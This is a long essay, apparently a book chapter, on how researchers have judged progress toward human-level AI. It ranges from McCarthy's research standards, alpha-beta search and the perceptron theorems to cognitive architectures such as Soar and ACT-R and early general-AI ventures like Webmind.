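Thirty person-years is a lot of work for a program like ATRANS, which handles one kind of message. If human-level AI means being able to do thousands of different jobs, and each takes as much work as ATRANS, the first thousand alone would take 30,000 person-years. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, observed that the field advances largely by tackling one task after another, so that one could write its history as a geography of the tasks it has mastered. The field can master more tasks this way without any single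 program becoming more general. A better sign of progress is that each new task takes less work, which a company's engineering time sheets might show but its total sales would not. If the first job takes thirty person-years, the second ten and the third two, the builders have something that carries over from one job to the next.

Schank wanted researchers to build products, because he thought they would face the real problems of intelligence only by building large programs. His test was whether a method would "scale up" from a few examples to many. In 1974 a colleague at Yale had a program that recognised the spoken numbers one to ten by comparing each sound with ten stored patterns. Schank decided that this was not AI, since it would need hundreds of thousands of patterns to recognise any word a speaker might say. He thought speech recognition needed a theory of how listeners use meaning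 to predict what they will hear.

Speech recognition did not end up relying on such theories, though the guess was reasonable. By 1991 Schank admitted that a program might store every English word, and by 1997 most speech recognition used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique. Judgements about whether a method will scale are forecasts, and faster computers can prove them wrong.

### Vicarious and the CAPTCHAs

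Some companies have offered one narrow success as evidence for a general method. In October 2013 Vicarious, a Californian company that aimed to build general intelligence, announced that its software could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. It reported success rates of up to 90% on CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo and PayPal. The company presented the result as an early sign that its brain-inspired approach worked, but it did not publish the method.

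Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, publicly dismissed the announcement as hype. He didn't think breaking CAPTCHAs was an interesting task, and he warned that exaggerated claims had damaged AI several times before. In 2003, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already solved a simple type of CAPTCHA 92% of the time, and nobody considered their program a step toward general intelligence. The newer CAPTCHAs were harder, but a narrow method might well have solved them too. So even if the announcement was true, it was weak evidence for Vicarious's larger claim. Investors seem to have been more impressed, since the company raised $40 million a few months later.

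Vicarious published its method in *Science* in 2017. The success rates were lower than those in the announcement, ranging from about 57% to 67% depending on the type of CAPTCHA. But the article was much better evidence, because it explained how the program separated overlapping letters and showed that it needed only a few examples of each character. A neural network trained for the same job had needed about 50,000 times as much data. The program also did well on some other tests of reading characters. By Chollet's standard, needing so little data counts for more than the success rate, though all the tests were about recognising shapes. Vicarious went on to make software for industrial robots, and a sister company of Google bought it in 2022.

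### The AI effect

Defenders of AI have long complained that critics change what counts as thinking. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something clever, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". People call this the AI effect. If it is only a prejudice, critics can deny progress forever by discounting each problem once someone solves it.

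Schank had seen people lose interest in chess programs and in machines that read printed letters. He gave three reasons: the novelty wears off, people confuse a program that does something intelligent with a model of human intelligence, and the work of finishing a program looks like ordinary software engineering. The first and third explain the loss of interest, but they are no reason to think less of the result.

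A better reason is that the way a problem was solved can itself be new evidence. Before anyone has built a champion chess program, a judge has to guess how likely one is without general intelligence. Suppose, again for illustration, that a judge in 1960 gives an approach a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, of leading to general intelligence. The judge thinks the approach has a 50% chance of producing a champion if it leads to general intelligence and a 1% chance if it does not. A champion program would then have a likelihood ratio of 50 and raise the judge's estimate to about 85%. Now the judge learns that the program won by very fast search, and that with such a machine a purely narrow approach would also have succeeded about half the time. The ratio falls to 1 and the estimate returns to 10%. The judge has corrected a mistaken guess about what chess requires, which is different from moving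 the goalposts.

Chollet adds, much as Hernández-Orallo did, that the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to its builders. He thinks people who complain of the AI effect wrongly credit that intelligence to the program.

McDermott's point about blind search limits this defence. A critic has to show that the program's particular procedure would fail on other tasks. Saying that the program is "just" following a procedure is not enough, since that would be true of any intelligent machine and perhaps of the brain. This was easy to show for Deep Blue, but it is much harder for a system that also does well on tasks nobody prepared it for, even if the critic understands how the system works.

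A critic who revises the meaning of a result should also admit to having been wrong about the task, as Douglas Hofstadter, the co-creator of Copycat, openly did. In 1979 he predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might even be bored by chess. In 1996, when Deep Blue was already winning games against Kasparov, he said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought". He had narrowed his idea of thinking. Shannon wrote in 1950 that a good chess machine would force people either to do that or to admit that machines can think.

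## Mechanisms and controlled experiments

McCarthy was unhappy with AI papers in general long before he compared chess programs to racing fruit flies. As president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 1984, he planned to write its members four messages but managed only two because the one about standards was so difficult. In *We Need Better Standards for AI Research*, McCarthy (1984) complained of a "Look, ma, no hands" syndrome, in which a paper reports only that a computer has done something no computer did before. Readers can't tell what science has gained or how the work would help anyone else.

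McCarthy was concerned that a program which does well on a few sample problems may be specialised to those problems, and that readers have no easy way to find out. He suggested that if a topic allows nothing better than this, it might be too hard for the state of the art at the time. He didn't accuse anybody of cheating, and he had no reason to think the average work in AI was worse than in other fields.

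He preferred papers that identify a new mechanism and show that it is necessary or sufficient for some class of problems. A mechanism is sufficient if a program that has it can solve every problem in the class, and necessary if no program can solve them without it. Either claim needs a time limit, because a program with unlimited time could play perfect chess by trying every possible sequence of moves. A result of this kind covers problems the author has never seen, and other programmers can use the mechanism in their own work.

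### What McCarthy asked of authors and referees

McCarthy wanted every author to state how general a program was. A thesis often described a broad class of problems and then reported results on a single example, so the author might not know whether the program could solve any others. He thought the best time to write the statement was after the program had solved its examples, when the author knew what compromises that had required.

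McCarthy also wanted other people to repeat the work. A paper should describe its methods well enough for a skilled programmer to write a new version and test it, which Lenat's thesis on AM did not do. Where possible, referees should run the program themselves. McCarthy thought repetition should be easier in AI than in physics or biology, because AI researchers used much the same computers and programming languages. He proposed it as a task for new graduate students, who would enjoy finding a simple example that a program ought to solve but couldn't. Authors who expected a student to look for such examples would be more careful about claiming generality.

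Programs that handled ordinary language were the hardest to judge, and researchers often didn't believe each other's claims. McCarthy offered them a challenge in which he would provide an alphabetical list of the words in a news story and another of the words in some questions about it. The builders would prepare their program for those words and describe its limitations, and only after that would they receive the story and the questions. The result would show how many questions the program could answer and how well its builders understood it.

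Revealing only the vocabulary beforehand is a clever design, because nobody can prepare replies to sentences they haven't seen. But a list containing "hostage", "bank" and "police" still reveals a good deal about the story. In a second challenge, a program would have to find the population of Palo Alto by querying a census database through the interface meant for human users, again with only the vocabulary known beforehand.

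McCarthy thought both challenges deserved a prize but were no substitute for scientific criteria, and he took the same view of the Turing test. He thought a test with a well-advised examiner could convince sceptics that human-level AI had arrived, but that researchers could not use it to determine whether they had found a useful mechanism.

### Alpha-beta search

His own example of a mechanism was alpha-beta search. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, dates the published idea to 1958 and mentions evidence that it began earlier, with McCarthy's group at MIT. The first chess programmers had missed it, although human players do something similar. A player who notices that a move would lose the queen to one reply doesn't study the other replies.

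In Marsland's small example, a program can make move A or move B. The opponent has two replies to each, and the program then has two moves after each reply, which gives eight end positions. The program gives each end position a score. It chooses moves that lead to a high score, and the opponent chooses moves that lead to a low one.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Scores of the end positions |
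|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5, 4 |
| A | A2 | 6, 1 |
| B | B1 | 9, 7 |
| B | B2 | 3, 2 |

1. After A1 the program would choose the 5, so A1 is worth 5.
2. The first score after A2 is 6. The program could get at least 6 there, so the opponent would prefer A1. The program skips the last position under A2 and values A at 5.
3. B1 is worth 9 and B2 is worth 3. The opponent would choose B2, so B is worth 3.
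4. The program plays A.

The program has examined seven of the eight positions. If it had looked at B2 before B1, it would have found that B was worth no more than 3 and could have skipped the 9 and the 7 as well. It would then have examined only five positions, the fewest possible for a tree of this shape. Whatever the order, alpha-beta always chooses the same move as a full search, unlike the heuristics that sometimes discard good moves.

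With W moves at each turn and a search D turns deep, a full search examines Wᴰ end positions. If the program always happens to try the best move first, alpha-beta examines

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For the small tree this gives 2² + 2¹ − 1 = 5. A chess position has about 35 moves, so a full search four turns deep examines 35⁴ = 1,500,625 end positions. Alpha-beta needs 35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449, about one six-hundredth as many. This is also a lower limit, because no search can be sure of the exact value of such a tree with fewer.

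A program that could always identify the best move would not need to search, and alpha-beta saves nothing if moves are tried in the worst order. But simple guesses work well, such as trying captures first, or a move that has just refuted a similar line. According to *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, real chess programs order moves almost perfectly, so the lower figure is realistic.

McCarthy thought alpha-beta was clearly necessary, since a program without it may have to examine the square of the number of positions it would examine with it. This is right for programs that examine every line to a fixed depth, but AlphaZero played at champion level without alpha-beta, so good chess in general does not require it.

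Alpha-beta does not prevent the combinatorial explosion either. Each extra turn multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35. At Deep Blue's speed, looking 20 turns ahead would still take more than ten months.

Alpha-beta also depends entirely on the scores it is given. Marsland describes the horizon effect, a defect in which a program puts off a loss until just after the last turn it examines and so scores the loss as avoided. In his example, a program looking eight turns ahead might give up four pawns and score its queen as saved, and alpha-beta would only find the same bad move faster.

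Alpha-beta is a lasting result about game search, but that does not establish how far it advanced AI toward human level. It requires two players with opposite aims, a list of legal moves and a way to score positions, and few everyday problems have all three.

### What single-layer perceptrons cannot do

Researchers can also prove that a mechanism is insufficient. The best-known such proofs concern the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) analysed a version whose input is a grid of black and white squares. It has many detectors, each of which outputs 1 or 0 depending on the colours of some of the squares. The machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights but not the detectors.

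Researchers already knew that training would find suitable weights if any existed. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, asked for which patterns they do exist, a question they could not find anywhere in the large literature on perceptrons. One of their theorems, which they repeated in the book, is this:

*To decide whether the number of black squares is odd, a perceptron must have at least one detector that depends on every square in the grid.*

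Suppose there are two squares and each detector looks at only one of them. A black first square adds a to the total, a black second square adds b, and the threshold is t. With no black squares the answer must be no, so t is at least 0. With one black square the answer must be yes, so a and b are each greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, so the machine also outputs yes for two black squares, where the answer must be no. No choice of weights therefore gives the right answer in every case.

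Liu (2023) goes through the general proof in *Reading Perceptrons*. The answer depends only on the number of black squares, n, so one can average the weights over every rearrangement of the grid and get a total that also depends only on n. If no detector looks at more than k squares, this total is a polynomial in n of degree at most k. As n goes from 0 to the size of the grid, the correct answer alternates between no and yes with each added black square. A polynomial of degree k can cross the threshold at most k times, so k must be at least the number of squares in the grid. On a 10-by-10 grid, some detector must look at all 100 squares, which defeats the purpose of combining small pieces of evidence.

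Minsky and Papert proved a similar result about telling whether a figure is in one piece. Whatever the limit on how many squares each detector can look at, a perceptron can't do this correctly for every figure on a large enough grid.

Many readers took these theorems to cover neural networks in general. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that people had read the book as proof that the whole approach was dead, when it had shown "something much less". He admitted that the book misleadingly suggested that such simple networks were the heart of the approach. Minsky and Papert had also guessed, without proving it, that the extension to more layers was "sterile". The sociologist Olazaran argues that the broad reading became the official one because symbolic AI was establishing itself as an institution, with money and authority to distribute.

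The 1967 paper already contained an answer to the broad reading. It mentioned machines proposed by A. Gamba, in which one layer of perceptrons feeds another, and noted that these solve the odd-or-even problem neatly. For two squares, one unit detects whether at least one square is black and another whether both are. The output is yes if the first unit is on and the second is off. For 100 squares, 100 units can detect whether at least 1 square is black, at least 2, and so on, with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. The total is 1 if the number of black squares is odd and 0 if it is even. Each of these units looks at the whole grid, so the theorem still holds, but it does not prevent the layered machine from solving the problem.

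In 1969, researchers lacked a good way to train the units in the middle of a network. By 1986 they had back-propagation, which works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to an error. Papert described a network that learned the two-square problem after 2,232 rounds of training. He asked whether people should be impressed that it learned at all or struck by how slowly it learned, and he thought it more useful to study which tasks such a network learns easily.

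In a later online comment, Minsky pointed out that back-propagation had refuted none of the theorems, because they are about whether suitable weights exist, not how to find them. He also suggested that a multilayer network would need about as many layers as the grid has squares to determine whether a figure is in one piece, though he said he had no decent proof.

This suggestion is wrong. A first set of units can record which pairs of black squares are neighbours. The next layers can then compute which pairs are joined by a path of up to two steps, then four, then eight, and so on. A grid of 100 squares needs seven doublings, with two layers for each. The network needs millions of units, but the number grows roughly as the cube of the number of squares, far slower than the exponential growth Minsky expected. So even Minsky, who co-wrote the theorems, applied them to machines they don't cover.

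### Problems without a compact theory

McCarthy's standard works best when a problem has a solution simple enough to state. David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, had already argued that some problems may not have one. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separated the theory of a computation (what is computed and why) from the algorithm (how it is computed). The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, has one theory and several algorithms. Marr called a theory of this kind a Type 1 theory and wrote that once somebody has found it, "it never has to be done again".

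Other problems may be solved only by many processes acting at once, with no description simpler than the processes themselves. Marr called this a Type 2 theory and gave predicting how a protein folds as a likely example. Many forces act on the molecule, and only a few matter at any moment, but almost all matter at some point, so a theory that leaves some out will fail.

Marr thought a clean theory was valuable even before anyone built a polished program, but that a large collection of processes was interesting only if it worked well, because it had no other virtue. By this rule he dismissed most of the famous early programs, including ELIZA and SHRDLU, as either too simple to be interesting theories or too complicated for how poorly they performed. He still thought this exploration had been necessary, but that it was a mistake to overrate its results.

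Nobody can be sure which type a problem is. If researchers fail to find a compact theory, there may be none, or they may have obscured it with hundreds of small programming decisions. Marr treated the distinction as a spectrum and suspected that even English grammar might be nearer to Type 2.

Later results fit his suspicion fairly well. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold used a large neural network to predict the shapes of proteins very accurately, and language models write grammatical English without a compact theory of grammar. A referee applying only McCarthy's standard might have rejected both for failing to identify how the problem gets solved, while one applying Marr's rule would have accepted them because they work. The procedures for training these networks are compact, though, so researchers can still apply McCarthy's question to the training and ask which parts of it are necessary.

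### Removing parts to see what they do

Questions like that usually call for experiments. In 1988 Paul Cohen of the University of Massachusetts and a colleague divided AI research into five stages and listed questions to ask at each. These are some of them:

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Choose a task | Does it represent a larger class of tasks? What does it leave out? |
| Design a method | What does the method assume? When will it fail? |
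| Write a program | Did the author tune it to one example? Is its performance predictable? |
| Design experiments | Do the examples differ in kind? Do they include cases that should be too hard? |
| Analyse the results | Did the program do what the author predicted? Why does it work? |

Cohen and his colleague thought researchers built too many programs and evaluated too few. They also doubted that a long list of successes could by itself show that a program was general. They wanted to understand why a program worked so that they would have reason to expect it to work on new problems, just as people expect the sun to rise tomorrow because they know why it rises.

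One way to look for that reason is ablation, which means removing one part of a program to measure what that part contributes. The two researchers ran 125 experiments on different versions of their program, which designed mechanical devices such as pulley systems. They removed selected parts because they knew no other way to find out how the parts affected one another.

Removing one part of a program at a time can be misleading when the parts interact. Suppose a program solves 80 problems out of 100. It solves 78 without part A and 78 without part B, so both parts look almost useless. Without either, it solves 30. Each part can largely compensate for the loss of the other, which becomes clear only when both are removed. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten removable parts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions.

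Many programs stop working when they lose a part, so a researcher can instead replace a sophisticated part with a crude one, such as a complex control scheme with exhaustive search. Colby and Hilf did this when they gave PARRY random replies, but nobody did it for EURISKO's heuristics.

A large drop in performance after an ablation shows that the program needs the removed part, but another program might do the same task without it. For example, a chess program of the 1980s would have played much worse without alpha-beta search, but AlphaZero does not use it.

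### A survey of 150 papers

Few researchers were running experiments of this kind. Cohen (1991), in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, covers AAAI-90, the AAAI's conference of 1990. One person read all 160 papers and set aside ten that he did not understand or could not classify. Of the other 150:

- 89% gave at least one example, but only 42% described trials beyond it.
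- 30% demonstrated performance in some way, such as by measuring it or comparing it with another program's.
- 69% offered some analysis, most often of how an algorithm's running time grows in the worst case.
- 17% presented a hypothesis or prediction.
- Four papers, or under 3%, reported a negative result.

Of the papers, 70% did not demonstrate performance and 83% had no hypothesis or prediction. The first figure overstates the problem, because some of the papers were purely theoretical and had nothing to run. The second depends on what counts as a hypothesis. Cohen excluded worst-case results, which do not predict how a program will usually behave, and the mere expectation that a program would work. No second reader checked his judgements, but even if he had missed half of the hypotheses, two thirds of the papers would still have had none.

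One group of 104 papers dealt with formal models and algorithms, usually on abstract problems. Another group of 37 described whole systems, usually for more realistic tasks. Only eight papers combined the two approaches. Among papers that described a task with repeated trials, 91% of the first group demonstrated performance, compared with 36% of the second group, which had the more ambitious programs.

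Cohen used McCarthy's "Look, ma, no hands" as the motto for his discussion of the second group. He argued that building a program to show that it can exist tests nothing, because nobody had said it couldn't. A skilled programmer can nearly always get some version of a program to run, whether or not the idea behind it is good, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and a running program is weak evidence for the idea. A successful prediction is much better evidence if it could easily have failed.

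One of the exceptions he praised was an experiment by Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette. Their simulated agent had a filter that saved time by ignoring options that conflicted with its existing plans. They expected the filter to help, and tested it while varying how fast the agent's surroundings changed. The agent performed worse with the filter at every speed, though the difference shrank as the changes got faster. They inferred that a filter would be more useful to an agent that spent longer thinking about each option, and they planned to build one.

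Cohen doubted that the shared tests some funders were introducing would lead to more work like this. He thought researchers ran few experiments because they had no hypotheses to test, and that shared tests would mostly give them more performance results to report.

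## Whole architectures and their fit to human behaviour

Cohen wanted AI researchers to run more experiments, but Allen Newell doubted that the many experiments psychologists already ran were leading to an overall understanding of the mind. In *You Can’t Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) commented on a set of papers he thought excellent and asked where psychology would be after thirty more years and 300 more papers like them. He listed 59 phenomena psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions they were asking, such as whether the mind handles items one at a time or all at once. These questions never seemed to get settled. Researchers had written hundreds of papers in 18 years about how people report sounds that reach both ears at once, and yet another explanation had just appeared.

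Newell thought this was partly because people can do the same task by different methods. If an experimenter doesn't know which method a subject used, someone can always propose a new one to explain the result. Averaging over methods makes the problem worse. Suppose ten people each learn a rule all at once, the first on trial one, the second on trial two and so on. Their average score rises by ten points a trial, which looks like gradual learning.

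Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could write complete models that carried out the experimental task, or they could study one complex task, such as chess, until they understood all of it. They could also build a single program that did many of their small experiments, reading the instructions for each one as well as following them. This last idea led to work on cognitive architectures, which are fixed sets of memories, processes and control rules meant to support all of a mind's tasks. He made the full case for them in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990).

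He was more positive about AI because he thought new programs did everything earlier ones had done and more. One of his examples was SHRDLU, which Winograd soon abandoned.

### Why breadth is hard to fake

A researcher who writes a separate program for each task can design each program to suit its task. An architecture uses the same memories and control rules for every task, so a change that helps with one task may hurt performance on another. For example, a very small short-term memory may explain why people forget lists of digits, but that memory must also hold enough to follow a story. Newell complained that psychologists had not shown that a person with the memory they described could function intelligently.

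An architecture fixes only part of the program, though. The researcher still adds knowledge for each task, usually as rules. Most architectures are general enough to compute anything a computer can, so with enough rules even a bad one could do any task. The computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli compared architectures to programming languages. The fact that a program works well isn't evidence that its programming language is good.

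The psychologist Richard Young answered this well by looking at how much of the behaviour the added rules determine. The architecture deserves much of the credit if the rules mostly describe the task and the architecture works out what to do, but if they specify every step, the credit belongs to whoever wrote them. So breadth is hard to fake only when the additions are small or the system learns them itself.

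### One problem in Soar

John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell developed the Soar architecture at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. Its working memory holds facts about the current situation and goal, and its long-term memory holds if-then rules called productions. All rules whose conditions match working memory fire in parallel, and some of them propose actions or express preferences among them. A fixed procedure then picks an action. If the preferences do not determine a choice, Soar reaches an impasse.

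Suppose that block C is on block A, block B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B. Soar could solve this as follows:

1. Rules for legal moves propose three actions: move C to the table, put C on B, or put B on C.
2. No rule prefers any of them, so Soar reaches an impasse.
3. Soar automatically creates a subgoal, which is to choose among the three. Other rules now apply. They try each move on an imagined copy of the table and rate the result as good if one more legal move would achieve the goal.
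4. Moving C to the table gets a good rating, because A can then go on B. The other two moves leave A or B covered. Soar now prefers the first move, which ends the impasse.
5. Soar traces which facts from before the impasse led to this preference and makes them the conditions of a new rule. Its designers called this step chunking.

The new rule would, roughly, make Soar prefer moving Z to the table when Z is on X, nothing is on Z or Y, the goal is to have X on Y, and the move is possible. Soar can now solve the same problem with other blocks without an impasse. But the rule can be too general. If the goal includes putting Z on a fourth block, moving it to the table first may waste a move.

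No programmer has to tell Soar when to create a subgoal or what to learn from it. Chunking was its only learning mechanism at the time, so any kind of human learning that chunking could not produce would have counted against the theory.

### R1-Soar

Blocks on a table are a microworld, so Soar's developers needed a harder task. In 1985 they described R1-Soar, which they had built with two colleagues, including John McDermott, the creator of R1. R1 was the commercial program that configured DEC's computers, and R1-Soar did about a quarter of its job.

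Unlike R1, which rarely had to search, R1-Soar could start with only the basic operations and constraints of the task and search for a configuration. On one small order, this took about 1,700 decisions, or 150 when the researchers added expert rules to guide the search. With chunking and no expert rules, it took just under 500 decisions on the first attempt and seven on a second attempt at the same order. Chunking shortened even the first attempt because chunks from early in the problem helped later.

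R1-Soar's developers took this to show that a general architecture could use expert knowledge where it had some, reason from basic facts where it did not, and learn some of that knowledge itself. The fall from 1,700 decisions to under 500 is reasonable evidence for the last claim. The seven decisions are much weaker evidence, because a program that has just solved a problem can do well by remembering the answer.

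R1-Soar also left out the constant updating that R1 had needed. A small order could not show whether chunking would keep working as rules accumulated. Newell, Rosenbloom and Milind Tambe later found that some chunks took so long to match against working memory that learning slowed Soar down.

Soar later took on larger tasks. In the late 1990s it flew simulated aircraft in a military exercise with 5,000 participants, most of them simulated but some human pilots. The setting was much less predictable than a computer cabinet. However, people had written more than 5,000 rules for the task, so by Young's standard those people deserve much of the credit.

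### What a good fit shows

Psychologists also wanted an architecture to do tasks the way people do them, with similar timing and mistakes. In *Psychological Studies and Artificial Intelligence* (1983), Ringle urged AI researchers to adopt this standard. He suggested comparing a program's steps with what people do and report while solving the same problem, as Newell and Simon had done with GPS. He admitted that an improvised trick is often quicker for a single task, but expected human methods to save work in the long run because they adapt to so many tasks.

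A match with human behaviour is direct evidence only for a theory of people. It supports a route to human-level AI if copying people is a good way to get there, which varies from task to task. To support copying people, Ringle cited speech programs of the 1970s that combined sounds, grammar and meaning, as listeners do, but statistical methods later overtook them.

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon, makes unusually detailed predictions about people. It has a memory for facts and a set of production rules, which fire one at a time. A fact is easier to retrieve the more often and the more recently the system has used it. In the standard version, a use t seconds ago contributes 1/√t to the fact's strength, so a use 4 seconds ago adds 0.5 and a use 100 seconds ago adds 0.1. Every step also takes a definite time, so a model built in ACT-R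 needs at least a tenth of a second to press a button in response to a light.

In 2000 the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler criticized the practice of supporting theories by showing that they fit the data. A model with adjustable parameters might have fitted very different data equally well. They argued that a reader needs to know which results the model could not have fitted, how precise the data are, and whether the excluded results were ever plausible.

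Suppose an experiment has ten possible results, all equally likely if a model is wrong. The model has an adjustable parameter with ten settings, each of which predicts a different result. The researcher can therefore fit any result, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the fit is no evidence for the model. If a model without such a parameter predicts the correct result, the ratio is 10, which would raise a judge's estimate that the model is right from 10% to about 53%.

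The usual reply is that architectures can keep their parameters fixed across tasks. If the first experiment sets the parameters, and the same values must then predict a second experiment with ten equally likely results, a wrong model has a 10% chance of succeeding. Its chance of succeeding in both the second experiment and a third like it is 1%. Newell had already praised a thesis by Donald Dansereau that took a similar approach to modelling how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. The model had at least six parameters, such as the time to move a number between memories, and Dansereau measured them in separate small experiments instead of choosing values that fitted the multiplication times.

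Anderson and Christian Lebiere gave this reply for ACT-R. They reported that undergraduates in their classes were building models that predicted how long people would take, without adjusting any numbers to fit. This restores much of the force of a good fit, but not all of it, because a researcher whose rules for a task predict the wrong times can still try different rules.

Even a good prediction may not favour one architecture over another. An ACT-R model of how children learn past tenses explained why irregular verbs tend to be common. The model retains an irregular form only if the verb is used often enough. Tadepalli pointed out that any system learning from imperfect data needs more examples to learn an exception. If so, the model's success gives little reason to prefer ACT-R to its rivals.

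### The Newell test

Newell twice listed 13 things that a theory of the human mind should account for. In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere condensed his lists into 12 criteria, which they called the Newell test. They applied it to ACT-R and to "classical connectionism", by which they meant fairly simple neural networks trained with back-propagation or similar methods.

| Criterion | Question | Connectionism | ACT-R |
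|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it compute almost anything, but with lapses? | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Can it respond as fast as people? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Would its behaviour be useful in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does it perform as its knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
| Dynamic behaviour | Can it cope with changing surroundings? | Mixed | Better |
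| Knowledge integration | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Is it ready for a language test? | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what awareness does? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Can it learn in all the ways people do? | Better | Better |
| Development | Can it explain how children's abilities develop? | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Does it relate to how minds evolved? | Worst | Worst |
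| Brain | Do its parts correspond to processes in the brain? | Best | Worse |

The grades rank each theory's performance across the criteria and do not compare one theory with another. Connectionism's "better" on language means that it did better there than on most other criteria. Anderson and Lebiere first planned to give letter grades to ACT-R alone. Reviewers persuaded them to add a second theory, but they thought it improper to grade their own theory in competition with someone else's. They therefore required each theory to receive one "best", four "betters", two "mixeds", four "worses" and one "worst".

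This stopped them from flattering ACT-R, but it also meant the grades could not measure progress, because a theory that failed almost completely would receive the same set of grades as one that was nearly finished. Some readers missed this, including Wayne Gray and two colleagues, who used ACT-R to study how people work with machines. They counted the grades on the six criteria that mattered most to them, found one "best" and four "betters" for ACT-R but only two "betters" for connectionism, and wrongly took this as support for choosing ACT-R.

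Commentators also objected to the choice of opponent. Stephen Grossberg, who had developed a different family of networks, called it a straw man, and others agreed that newer networks or hybrids of networks and rules would have done better. Paul Verschure rated his own robot-control system, giving it three "bests" and no "worst", a kind of self-assessment that Anderson and Lebiere's quota ruled out.

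Other objections concerned the criteria. Niels Taatgen, who had built the past-tense model, thought the test gave too much weight to what a theory can do and too little to what it rules out. In his view, a theory of human learning should also be unable to learn things that people can't. Hongbin Wang and two colleagues warned that a researcher could raise a score by joining separate theories, which would defeat Newell's purpose.

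James McClelland, David Plaut and two co-authors, who worked on neural networks, preferred studying a few tasks in depth to covering many. One early network read ordinary words well but made many mistakes with invented ones. Critics blamed its lack of explicit rules, but later work traced the mistakes to the way it represented letters and sounds. Networks with better representations read invented words about as well as people do. A researcher content with roughly the right results on many tasks might not have looked for the cause.

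Anderson and Lebiere wrote that connectionist models were "hardly ready to take the SAT", the American college entrance exam. They suspected that connectionists who tried to meet all 12 criteria would end up with theories more like ACT-R. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing section. GPT-4 is a far larger and more elaborate network than the ones they graded, but it still learned by adjusting connections and has no separate stores of facts and rules like ACT-R's.

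### Laird and Wray's requirements

In 2010 Laird and Robert Wray drew up 12 requirements for an architecture meant to achieve human-level intelligence. None of them concerned the brain, evolution or human reaction times, so the list suits a judge who cares about what a machine can do and not how closely it resembles a person. In outline, the architecture must:

- keep one fixed structure for all tasks;
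- have a system of symbols;
- use large and varied bodies of knowledge, from the specific to the general, including knowledge tied to one sense, such as sight;
- hold beliefs about things it cannot currently perceive;
- use knowledge about how to control its actions and about its own thinking;
- think briefly or at length, as the situation requires;
- learn in many ways, including bit by bit while it works.

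Adams and colleagues adopted the list for their roadmap but replaced the requirement of a fixed structure with a rule that a system must not need reprogramming for new tasks. This rule still prevents builders from redesigning a system for each task, but allows the system to alter its own structure as it develops.

The requirement for symbols is more doubtful because it specifies a mechanism, while most of the other requirements specify abilities. Newell's lists included a similar item, which Anderson and Lebiere replaced with the ability to bring different pieces of knowledge together, which symbols were supposed to provide. A judge who insists on symbols might reject a machine that has this ability but gets it another way.

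Laird and Wray warned that meeting some of the requirements "does not guarantee that such an architecture can be extended" to meet the rest while still satisfying the first ones. ACT-R had already run into a mild form of this problem. Its developers first attached parts for perception and movement, borrowed largely from another architecture, then found they had to redesign how it handled memory and goals to match. This improved the system, but it meant changing parts that already worked. An architecture that meets eight of the 12 requirements might therefore need four additions or a new design, and a funder can't tell which from the count alone.

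Laird and Wray also saw that it would be hard to find tasks that require everything on the list at once. Without such tasks, researchers can meet each requirement with a different model. Much of the evidence for ACT-R in 2003 was of this kind, with separate models for driving, air traffic control, arithmetic and analogy. Most of these models pursued a single goal, and none had anything like a person's store of knowledge. Newell had asked for one program that would read the instructions for each task, but researchers had mostly written a new set of rules for each one.

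## Designs offered before a working system

Soar and ACT-R ran on computers, so a judge could watch them do a task and see how many rules somebody had added for it. Around 2000, several small teams that openly aimed at general intelligence had less to show. They offered written designs for a whole mind before they had a working system. McDermott had complained in 1976 about a milder form of this practice, in which researchers wrote up version II of a program when only version I existed.

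A design description can be evidence that its author has a theory of why certain parts would produce intelligence, and has specified those parts well enough for other people to build them. Readers can judge the theory, and programmers can test the specification by trying to follow it. The description is much weaker evidence that the finished system would be generally intelligent, which is what a funder most wants to know. Engineers can calculate whether an unbuilt bridge will stand because they have a tested theory of how its parts carry loads, but nobody had a comparable theory of how programs for memory, language and reasoning would behave once connected.

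### Webmind and its successors

The mathematician Ben Goertzel co-founded Webmind, a New York company, in 1997. According to Goertzel's résumé, it raised roughly $21 million from private investors. About 45 people, most of them in Brazil, worked on its AI Engine, a large network whose nodes stood for words, concepts or sets of data and whose links stood for relationships between them. Separate modules for reasoning, language, numerical data and other tasks worked on the same network, and the designers expected intelligence to come from the modules' interaction.

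In the spring of 2001, Goertzel, Wang and colleagues reported in *Digital Intuition* that version 0.5 was the first to run all the modules together. They estimated that they had written 85–90% of the code for "real AI". Version 1.0, due in autumn 2002, would hold intelligent conversations, and version 2.0, due in December 2003, would improve its own source code. But the company was already filing for bankruptcy, and several dozen of the staff were carrying on without pay.

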